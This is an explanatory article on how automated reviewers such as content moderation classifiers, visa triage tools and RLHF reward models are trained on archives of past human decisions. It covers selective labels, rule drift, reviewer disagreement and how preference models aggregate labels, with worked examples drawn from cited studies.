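# Training automated reviewers on past human decisions

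## How past decisions become an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is a model that makes or recommends decisions people used to make one case at a time, such as whether a post stays online, whether a visa application needs a closer look, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers commonly build one from a decision archive, a record of human reviewers' past decisions. Each entry pairs an item with a label, the verdict a reviewer recorded for it ("remove", "refuse", "answer A is better"). Training adjusts the model until its outputs on the archived items come close to the labels. An organization then runs the model on items that no person has reviewed yet.

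Content moderation has worked this way for a long time. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) traces it from lists of banned words, through classifiers (models that sort items into categories) that learned from labeled comments which words go with a verdict of "toxic", to large language models. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to justify their content restrictions in a public database, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* for that database includes fields for the facts, the dates and the role of automation. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a 2025 analysis of 439 million of these records from eight very large platforms, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plans to have AI systems take the lead in enforcement once they have consistently beaten its existing systems in tests,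 according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

### Three records

In April 2021, two months after the military coup in Myanmar, a Facebook user posted in Burmese about ways to cut off the army's money. One sentence swore at "ta-yote", which can mean either China or Chinese people, over Hong Kong. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, describes in its *Myanmar bot* decision how Facebook handled the post. Facebook's software sampled a reshare and sent it to a reviewer, whose verdict was to serve as training data for a classifier. The reviewer marked it as hate speech, and Facebook deleted the reshare. An internal bot then traced the original post, two more reviewers reached the same verdict, and a fourth rejected the user's appeal. The Board overturned this unanimous verdict because the post swore at a state, and the rules at the time prohibited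 attacks on people because of their national origin but not attacks on countries.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, streamlines the processing of some visitor visa applications. Its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of an applicant whom IRCC approved for a visit within the past ten years. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, software approves the eligibility part of routine files, and an officer still runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. Other files are sorted by complexity and go to officers for full review. Lawyers who handle refusals tend to talk about risk rather than complexity. One of them told New Canadian Media, in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers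 become more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it carries a high-risk flag.

The third record comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which publishes data for training chatbots. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers with human judgments of which is better. In one example on the dataset's page (NVIDIA, *HelpSteer 3*), the prompt is a request for a small JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence in three steps. Answer 1 attempts every step, while answer 2 leaves out the last. Three raters scored the pair −1, −3 and −2 on a scale from −3 (answer 1 much better) to 3 (answer 2 much better), and the record stores an overall preference of −2. All three preferred answer 1, though one wrote that it "needs some improvements" and another that it followed the instruction accurately and thoroughly.

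### From an item to an action

A platform's version of the process runs roughly like this:

1. An item arrives, because a user reported it or because software picked it out.
2. A reviewer reads it and reaches a verdict under the written rules.
3. The platform stores the verdict as a label. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) adds that reviewers also mark which rule the item broke.
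4. Developers train a model on many such pairs of item and label.
5. The model gives each new item a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how probable a violation is.
6. Software compares the score with thresholds that the platform has chosen.
7. Depending on the result, it removes the item, leaves it alone or refers it to a person.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and separate software that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers. The separation matters because somebody has to choose the threshold for removal. It depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and that can't be learned from past decisions, however many are stored. Suppose a platform regards a wrongful removal as four times as bad as leaving a violating post up. If a post breaks the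 rules with probability p, the expected harm of removing it is 4(1 − p) and the expected harm of leaving it up is p, so removal does less harm only when p is above 0.8.

The last step differs in the other two settings. IRCC automates only the favorable side, since its tools approve or refer applications but never refuse them or recommend refusal. With chatbot answers, there is usually no threshold. A reward model is trained on preference labels to score answers, and a training procedure uses those scores to push a chatbot toward higher-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

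### OpenAI's moderation model of 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by Markov, Zhang and colleagues, is an early and unusually full account of the whole process. They built the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, which outside developers can use to check text. The classifier scored text in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus the most severe forms of the first three.

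The team spent most of its effort on the labels. Vague instructions made annotators fall back on their own judgment, and their inconsistent labels gave the model conflicting examples, so the team held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. It also audited the annotators. Plain agreement with the auditor was a poor measure because some categories were very rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so an annotator who never marked anything as self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time on such a sample. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten items that annotators had labeled undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%.

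To find labeling errors, the team also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged items where the prediction and label disagreed. If an audit of some flagged items found more than 30% of them mislabeled, annotators relabeled all the flagged items.

Undesired content is rare, so a random sample of user traffic would give annotators almost nothing but harmless text. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, combining a random sample with items that the current model scored high or close to 0.5, where it was least certain. About 40% of the model-selected items received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and models trained on the selected items improved faster in every category. However, each model's scores affect which examples its successor learns from. Including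 some random items limits the resulting distortion.

### Two training objectives

Training needs a number that says how far the model is from the labels. For verdicts the usual choice is cross-entropy. If the label y is 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "safe", and the model's score is p, the loss on that item is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The loss is close to zero when the model gives a high probability to the verdict the reviewer recorded, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

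Markov and colleagues at OpenAI noticed that their model could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. The training data contained 21 examples with that phrase. Annotators had labeled 17 of them undesired and 4 safe, including a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants will land you in jail. Markov and colleagues thought this imbalance was a possible cause of the error. If a model saw only the phrase, it would have to give all 21 examples the same score, p. Its average loss would be 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.89 at p = 0.99, with a minimum of 0.49 at p = 17/21, or about 0.81. A real model does better because it reads the rest of the sentence, but for any items it cannot tell apart, the score that minimizes loss is still the share that reviewers marked as violations.

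Preferences need another step, since nobody has labeled either answer as good or bad in itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the Bradley-Terry model as the most common basis for a reward model. It dates from 1952 and turns comparisons into scores. Each answer gets a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

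Say the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. If the rater did prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater preferred B, the loss is 1.31. This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with the label "A won" in place of "hateful".

The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so the reward model learns nothing from a comparison about whether either answer was good. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For the JavaScript pair, that would replace the −1, the −3 and the −2 with the single fact that answer 1 won. In separate written feedback on answer 1, one annotator thought the program inserted the wrong letter and another called the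 code fully correct. If the first annotator was right, both programs fail the task, and a chatbot trained on this pair learns to prefer the one that fails less badly.

### Imitating verdicts and applying rules

Neither formula contains the rules. A model trained with either one learns to imitate the verdicts of people who had read the rules or at least attended the training, so the rules influence it only indirectly.

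The alternative is to give a language model the written rules and the item, and ask whether the item breaks them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model built for this, and contrasts it with the traditional classifier, which infers a boundary indirectly from many labeled examples. Rule changes are faster with a model that reads the rules because it needs only the new text, whereas a traditional classifier usually has to be retrained, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. However, OpenAI acknowledges in the *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its rule-reading model.

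The Myanmar post suggests one reason why. Facebook told the Oversight Board that it treats the swear phrase as aimed at both the Chinese people and the Chinese state unless the user makes clear that they mean only the state. The public rules didn't include this default. A model trained on the Burmese team's verdicts would probably learn it without anyone writing it down, while a model given only the public rules could not. Given how the case ended, it may not be good for a model to learn it.

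Many working systems mix both approaches. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists tools that approve eligibility for overseas visitor visas and for spouses by combining rules that officers wrote with rules that machine learning drew from data. The tool it lists for work permit extensions uses only officers' rules. IRCC says that all of these rules take an if-then form that people can read, and that lawyers and migration officers review them before use. A readable rule can still be an imitation of past decisions, if software found it by looking for what officers tended to approve. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024) describes a different mixture at Google, where a language model given more than twenty sets of rules, all in one prompt, settled 41.5% of a review queue, so human raters could spend their time on the borderline items.

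### New items and changed rules

An archive of past decisions can become outdated in two ways that are easy to confuse. New items can differ from the archived ones while the correct verdict on any given item stays the same, or the correct verdict on the same item can change. We call the second change rule drift.

Emojis are an example of how the items under review can change. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) concerned two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. Meta had left both up, and the Board overturned both decisions. The rules already covered this kind of hatred, but the way of expressing it was newer. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board asked Meta to keep the training data for its automated enforcement up to date and suited to each region. The old labels remain correct in such a case, but new ones need to be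 added.

When rules change, some old labels become wrong. While the Board was still considering the Myanmar post, Facebook rewrote its hate speech rules to prohibit some attacks on "concepts, institutions, ideas, practices, or beliefs" linked to a protected group, when the attacks are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination. The same post attacking an institution could therefore be allowed one month and prohibited the next. Training a model on more examples from before the change would only reinforce the outdated answer.

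Developers can face both problems at once when they use someone else's archive. Markov and colleagues found that public datasets consisted largely of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while their own users sent much longer prompts. The datasets also defined categories differently. On a test set labeled under OpenAI's categories, their model detected hate better than Perspective, a Google tool for scoring comments (0.80 against 0.69 on a measure where 1 is perfect). Perspective was better at detecting threats in a dataset from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it (0.75 against 0.61 for OpenAI's model), though the two sets of categories matched only approximately. Each model did better on the labels closest to those it had learned from, so its accuracy measures how well it matches a particular group of reviewers and their rules.

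A classifier that gave the Myanmar post a score of 0.95 would have agreed with all four people at Facebook who looked at it, and it would have done well on any test made from that team's other verdicts. By the Board's reading, it would still have been wrong about the post. Agreement with past verdicts shows how well a model predicts reviewers' decisions, but not whether those decisions were correct.

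## What the record of decisions leaves out

Reviewers see only a small part of what people post, so a decision archive has verdicts only for that part. Researchers call such labels selective. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes the general situation, in which human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge released them, so the records contain no such outcome for anyone kept in jail.

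Missing information is easier to recover in moderation than in bail decisions, because a platform can still review a post that was never reviewed, whereas nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Developers often skip this review and treat every post that is still online as acceptable, which takes less work.

### Posts that nobody reviewed

Suppose users write 1,000,000 posts. Reviewers open 10,000 of them, remove 4,000 and approve 6,000, and the archive stores the 990,000 unopened posts as acceptable. If 2% of the unopened posts break the rules, 19,800 violations carry the wrong label. That is only about 2% of the posts labeled acceptable, but nearly five times the 4,000 violations labeled correctly.

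Wrong labels can greatly lower the scores a model gives to violations. If a model could distinguish violations from acceptable posts but not from each other, it would give each violation a score of about 0.17, because only 4,000 of the 23,800 violations are labeled as violations. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.8 would remove none of them.

Lowering the threshold would fix this if the 4,000 removed posts were a random sample of all violations, because every violation's score would shrink by the same factor. But some kinds of violation reach reviewers much more often than others. Say half of the 23,800 violations are pornography and half are personal attacks, and reviewers removed 3,500 of the first kind and 500 of the second. The scores would then be about 0.29 for pornography and 0.04 for personal attacks, and a threshold low enough to catch the attacks would probably also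 flag many acceptable posts.

The 2% is close to what researchers found on Bluesky, a social network that publishes the labels its moderators and software attach to posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, drew 1,000 random posts from 2025 and judged 27 of them unsafe under Bluesky's label definitions. Bluesky had labeled six of these, which leaves 21 unsafe posts among 994 unlabeled ones. All six had labels that software usually applies, such as the pornography label. Other labels, such as "rude" and "threat", depend on moderators, who mostly see what users report. The researchers judged that 17 posts needed one of these labels, but none had it. The numbers are small and the researchers did the judging themselves, so the exact rate is uncertain.

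The wrong labels also cluster among posts that resemble the ones Bluesky labeled. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, examined the 1,000 unlabeled posts most similar to labeled ones and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. A model trained on Bluesky's public labels, with all other posts treated as safe, would therefore get contradictory examples where clear examples matter most.

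Reddit's volunteer moderators remove only a small share of antisocial comments, by one estimate. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of the site's most popular communities. They tuned classifiers to catch almost every possible violation of eight widely shared norms, then had people check a sample of the flagged comments. They estimated that moderators had removed about one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Moderators were most likely to act on pornography and bigotry, and least likely to act on inflammatory political comments and misogynistic or vulgar ones. They left some violating comments up on purpose, because a few communities allow content that breaks these norms.

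Researchers outside Reddit often have to infer what moderators decided. For *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) built an archive of 1.8 million comments from 56 communities. They copied comments as users posted them, checked later which ones moderators had removed, and counted the rest as kept. In English, moderators had removed just under 2%. To study errors, Ye and colleagues looked at 1,000 removed and 1,000 kept comments. About 2% of these 2,000 were still online even though two classifiers, one for offensive language and one trained on removals, had both flagged them. One told another user "you're pathetic". Ye and colleagues write that moderators had approved these comments, and suggest that moderators' biases may be to blame. But their method can't distinguish a comment that a moderator approved from one that no moderator opened.

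### Approved posts

Some Reddit communities publish full logs of their moderators' actions, including approvals. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, used more than two years of these logs to test how leaving approved comments out of the training data affects a classifier. The study covered 49 English-language communities, each with at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments. Samory dropped very short comments and those on which moderators had taken conflicting actions, and added a comparison group of comments that no moderator had reviewed.

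The approved comments scored higher than the unreviewed ones on automated measures of anger, toxicity and swearing, and on most of these measures they were closer to the removed comments. This isn't surprising, since moderators usually review a comment because a user or a filter has objected to it.

For each community, Samory trained simple classifiers on word frequencies, using equal numbers of comments from each group. Classifiers trained to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones had a median accuracy of 74%. The same classifiers were 58% accurate at separating removed comments from approved ones. They recognized only 46% of the approved comments, so they would have deleted more than half of what moderators had decided to keep. Classifiers trained on approved comments reached 66% accuracy on this task, which was still harder than separating removed comments from unreviewed ones.

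A modern language model would probably beat word frequencies at both tasks, and communities that publish their logs may not be typical. The lesson about testing is more lasting, since a developer with no approved comments would have seen only the 74%. D'Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

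Using unreviewed posts as the examples of acceptable content can therefore make a model too lenient toward violations that people rarely report and too harsh toward heated posts that reviewers would read and allow. In the example with a million posts, reviewers removed 40% of the posts they opened and approved the other 6,000. A developer who discards those approvals teaches the model to remove nearly everything that resembles a reviewed post.

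Samory also tried substitutes for the missing approvals. Training classifiers on unreviewed comments with the worst user votes raised the share of approved comments they recognized from 46% to 54%. Using the unreviewed comments most similar to removed ones gave 53%. The most toxic unreviewed comments were the worst substitute, perhaps because moderators would have removed many of them if they had reviewed them.

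Statistical corrections exist, but they need information that moderation archives often lack. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method relies on differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would jail, and the outcomes of those extra releases help test a model. Posts that nobody opened have no equivalent of the lenient judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding labels where human decisions are so consistent that they seem to reflect expertise, but leaving a post unopened isn't a decision about it. Reviewing a random sample avoids the problem, though at Bluesky's rate a thousand reviews would find only about two dozen violations.

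### Verdicts without reasons

Even when an item was reviewed, the record may contain only the verdict. Suppose that in an archive of visa files, every refused applicant had low savings and no earlier travel, while every approved applicant had higher savings and had traveled before. A model can fit these files perfectly by refusing people with low savings, by refusing people who have never traveled, or by some mixture of the two. These rules can give different decisions for an applicant with low savings and ten earlier trips. Another thousand files of the same two kinds wouldn't show which rule the officers followed, but an officer's note that a refusal was for lack of funds would at least show the reason in that case.

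Storing the name of the rule may not be enough to show why a reviewer applied it. A reviewer would have labeled the Myanmar post hate speech whether they took "ta-yote" to mean Chinese people or found it ambiguous and applied Facebook's default.

Samory notes that Reddit's own logs include the reason for a sanction, but the archive that Ye and colleagues assembled from outside has only the removals. To see whether a model could learn the reasons, three annotators read 145 removed comments from a community about stocks and chose the rule that each had broken. Ye and colleagues set aside the "not sure" answers and one rare rule, and kept the 111 comments on which the annotators agreed most. A simple classifier could tell incivility, missing context and spam apart fairly well in these comments. However, these were the clear cases, and the reasons were outsiders' guesses about why moderators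 had removed the comments.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) points out that public agencies often give no reasons for a decision unless somebody challenges it. At those agencies, reasons exist only for decisions that someone had the time or money to challenge. Platforms have also been slow to give reasons. In 2021 the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook always tell users which specific rule it had applied to them, and the Board's tracking table lists this recommendation as only partly implemented.

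The record leaves out context as well as reasons. Bluesky attached 15.7 million labels to posts in 2025, but Singh and colleagues could retrieve the post for only 10.7 million of them. The rest had disappeared or were on servers that didn't respond. The team then judged 1,000 labeled posts without seeing the conversations around them. They agreed with Bluesky that a post was unsafe for 90.9% of standalone posts but only 71.5% of replies.

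Singh and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower on replies because annotators lacked context, and the annotators often noted that they needed more. But some of the gap must come from the mix of labels, since replies are much more likely to carry contested labels such as "rude", for which agreement was only 51%. Among posts labeled as threats, the annotators agreed with Bluesky more often on replies (90.5%) than on standalone posts (81.2%). The same was true of posts labeled "intolerant", although there were few standalone posts with either label.

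Working conditions can affect a label without being recorded in it. A reviewer with a quota and one minute per post can't read a long thread, and will probably choose whichever verdict seems safer. If supervisors punish missed violations more than wrongful removals, the safer verdict is "remove". A model trained on many such verdicts may learn to remove posts just because they take a long time to understand. Reviewers who are unsure also have to choose a verdict if the form has no "not sure" button.

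Whether a label exists can depend on procedure. Bluesky has a separate label for sexual themes in art. According to a Bluesky report that Singh and colleagues cite, moderators applied it mostly when users appealed after software had misclassified their drawings. Two similar drawings could have different labels because only one of the artists appealed.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Labels also depend on what people were asked. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal standard, guidelines for forum comments and a rule about dogs in an apartment building. Each rule listed three features, and an item with any one of them broke the rule. For example, a dog was unsuitable if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

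One group of online workers ticked which of the three features each dog had, without knowing about the rule. The researchers counted any ticked feature as a violation. A second group read the rule and said whether each dog broke it, then ticked their reasons from the same list of features. In each of the four settings, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 items.

People who were judging violations found fewer of them than the other method produced, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People judging violations also found 11 of the 12 features less often than people who were only describing what they saw. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. A third group knew the purpose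 of the exercise, such as finding dogs that would fit in small indoor spaces, but not the rule. Its answers still differed from those of the people judging violations.

The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgments of violations. In all four settings, models trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly found violations more often. The average loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

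Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. A person who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large might describe it as "large" but hesitate to call it a violation. If that is right, people already apply something like a threshold when they judge violations. A platform that trains on their verdicts and then sets a high threshold for removal, to avoid wrongful ones, may be counting the same concern twice.

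The numbers may not apply directly to content moderation. The workers were not professional moderators, and the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably overrepresented. The forum comments, which are closest to real moderation, showed the smallest share of significant differences.

Still, decision archives have an advantage here. They contain verdicts from people who knew they were judging violations, while a developer who buys new annotations may get descriptions instead. Ye and colleagues found a related mismatch on Reddit, where about 72% of the removed comments they checked by hand were not offensive. A classifier trained on offensive tweets ranked a removed English comment above a kept one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on actual removals raised this to 67%, a modest gain from more than a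 million comments.

### Larger archives and stored reasons

A larger archive can help fill accidental gaps, but it doesn't correct errors caused by how cases were selected for review. Ten million visa files will probably include some applicants with low savings and long travel histories, and their verdicts can show which feature mattered. But ten times as many posts, selected for review in the same way, would contain 198,000 mislabeled violations instead of 19,800, and the model would still learn a score of 0.17. More detail about each case doesn't always help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that extra information can only improve a risk score, focusing on the problem of biased labels.

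Another reply is to store reasons and let models learn from them. Majumdar and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They gave language models that can read images either Bluesky's written guidance or examples of its past decisions. Given only short label definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the number flagged, and helped more consistently than adding the general principles behind the rules. With the full guidance, Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, and 55% of what it flagged was unsafe. With typical examples of past decisions instead, the figures were 67% and 53%. Written guidance therefore did about as well as precedents, at a lower cost. But the models received this material in their prompts, not through training, and the principles explained the rules in general rather than individual verdicts,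 so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain from training on reviewers' reasons for each decision.

Surprisingly, the past decisions most similar to the post in question worked worst as examples. They made the models flag too many posts, especially as rude. This may be partly because the archive supplied no examples of heated posts that a moderator had read and approved. All the similar examples were posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful, and the safe examples came from a separate curated collection.

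A reason that a reviewer writes down after deciding may not be what decided the case. Balagopalan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's views of mixed evidence shifted to fit the verdict they were moving toward, though in the paper's own, much simpler task, it made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict or the features first. Training can also discard reasons that were recorded. A standard reward model, for example, would discard the raters' written comments on NVIDIA's JavaScript pair. Reviewers also write no reasons for posts they never open, so even perfect notes on the 10,000 reviewed posts would leave all 19,800 wrong labels in place.

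## How disagreement between reviewers is averaged away

Suppose 60% of a platform's reviewers would remove a certain post and 40% would keep it. If three reviewers chosen at random vote, the majority removes it about 65% of the time. With 101 voters, that rises to about 98%. More votes make the label a more reliable record of what most reviewers think, but it doesn't show that 40% disagree. If the same people are in the minority on a hundred such posts, all hundred labels can go against them.

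Training on every reviewer's separate verdict keeps more information, at least at first. For a post containing the phrase "all immigrants", the model learns the share of reviewers who would remove it, here 0.6. But that score doesn't show whether every reviewer was unsure or whether two groups were certain of opposite answers. Software then compares the score with a threshold, which discards even this hint of a split. It removes every such post if the threshold is 0.5 and none if it is 0.8.

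Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied this in HateXplain, a public dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels was 80% accurate on unanimous posts and 58% accurate on disputed ones. When it was wrong about a post that had split the workers between "hateful" and "offensive", it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. Training on the vote shares (two thirds hateful, one third offensive) lowered this to 0.65 but did not noticeably improve accuracy. A version with a separate output for each of 106 workers was even less overconfident, with an average of 0.50, but its accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%.

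Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed when people label the posts, because none of the later remedies worked. However, their test counts the majority label as correct, so a model that reproduced the minority's view on a 2–1 post would lose points, even though three other workers might have voted differently. The third version also averages its 106 outputs before it answers, which brings back the problem it was meant to solve. The overconfidence is probably the more important finding.

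### Disputed cases on Reddit

Experienced moderators disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering 4.3 million approvals and removals. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of all actions.

Most of these disputes seem to be humans correcting crude bots. In 87% of them a bot acted first and a human last, and usually the human restored something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". Only about 8% of disputes began and ended with a human, but the paper also reports that 54% involved only human moderators. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how often people overruled each other.

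The logs also miss a lot of disagreement, because a dispute appears only if a second moderator looks at the same comment and reverses the decision. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two earlier audits in which moderators of large Reddit communities made new decisions on old comments. These differed from the original decisions 26% of the time in one audit and 28% in the other. An archive with one decision per comment therefore contains many unmarked cases that a colleague would have decided differently.

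Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on a sample of 24,000 cases. They gave each model the comment and the community's description and rules, and treated the last moderator's action as correct. They scored the models by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to approvals and removals; tossing a coin would score roughly 0.5. Llama 70B, the best model overall, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes between humans. It scored 0.59 on disputes involving a bot, perhaps because many of these were easy cases that a keyword filter had got wrong.

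Human disagreement may not explain the 0.51, because the model also scored 0.51 on undisputed cases that involved a bot. The model didn't see the conversation around each comment, which might have settled some of the disputes. Alipour and colleagues suspect that better models won't help much, since these cases were also hard to predict by a separate measure. But that measure came from a much smaller and older model that read only the comment, so it doesn't show how well a current model would do with the whole thread. The sample is also unusual, as it consists mostly of political and controversial communities that chose to publish their logs, and the logs end in November 2022.

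### Scoring a model against each reviewer

Developers usually test a classifier against majority labels too, which hides the disagreement. A classifier that always predicted the majority label would get a perfect score, no matter how many reviewers disagreed with it. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing a classifier's predictions with the answer each person would usually give. Their method needs a dataset in which several people labeled each item, preferably with some of them labeling the same item twice.

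We can use the repeated labels to measure how often people contradict themselves. Let p be the probability that someone gives a label other than their usual one. Two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them is not the usual one, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). In a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", so p is about 0.176.

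Now take a comment with six "toxic" labels and four "not toxic" ones. If s is the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic", the expected share of toxic labels is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives

s = (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65.

The slips made opinion look more evenly divided than it was, but about 35% of people would still usually disagree with the majority.

The method then draws new labels for each comment from these corrected shares and tests the classifier against all of them. A popular type of classifier ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one 97% of the time when tested against majority labels, but only 73% of the time after the correction. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would also have reached only 73%, so a better model could hardly improve on that score. People mostly agree on which meaning of a word a sentence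 uses, and on that task the hypothetical classifier was still 99.7% accurate after the correction.

### Predicting individual reviewers

If one prediction can't satisfy everyone, a developer could train separate models for different groups. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. They trained simple classifiers on men's ratings, on women's ratings and on a balanced mix. The classifiers trained on men's ratings found 46% of the comments that men rated toxic and 42% of those that women did. Those trained on women's ratings found 47% and 43%, respectively.

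Classifiers that had learned from men's ratings and those that had learned from women's performed similarly, and both matched women's ratings less well than men's. They missed more of the comments that women found toxic. Binns and colleagues instead describe a tendency to flag comments that women found acceptable, but their own figures show no such difference between women and men. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did, so an average may have represented their views less well.

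In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) use a model to predict each person's rating of a comment separately, much as a streaming service predicts whether a particular viewer will like a film. Their dataset has about 108,000 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The raters also answered questions about themselves, including their gender, race and politics.

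A classifier that made a separate prediction for each rater had an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for one that made a single prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from differences between individuals in the same group. Splitting the labels by gender, as Binns and colleagues did, would miss these differences.

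To get a verdict on a new comment, a developer specifies the makeup of a jury, which usually has twelve seats. For example, half the seats might go to women, or four might go to members of the group the comment is about. Software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

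On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the predicted average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary classifier. In a separate study, online moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members on their juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, and using these juries changed 14% of the verdicts.

A jury still averages its members' ratings, so the minority is still outweighed. But the developer has to choose the members openly, with no guidance from the method on whose judgment ought to count. An ordinary majority vote uses the ratings of whoever happened to do the labeling.

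### Preference labels and the Borda count

With preference labels, strength of feeling can get lost as well. Suppose 60% of labelers gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40% gain nothing from A and 10 from B. If they all choose the answer that helps them more, the labels favor A by 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these labels best when it predicts a probability of 0.6 for A, which means

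r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

A chatbot trained on this reward model learns to give answer A, even though answer B has a higher average benefit (0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A).

A better training method couldn't fix this with the same labels. If the 40% gained only 1 from B, they would still choose B, and the labels would be identical. But B's average benefit would then be 0.4, and A would be the better answer on average.

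*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes the general problem of hidden context, which is anything that influences the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeler was. Its example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

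Ordinary preference learning provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

The Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two answers, but with three it can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of labelers rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although 60% of labelers prefer A to B.

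The result therefore depends on which other answers were compared, because without C the reward model would have scored A higher than B. Labelers can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

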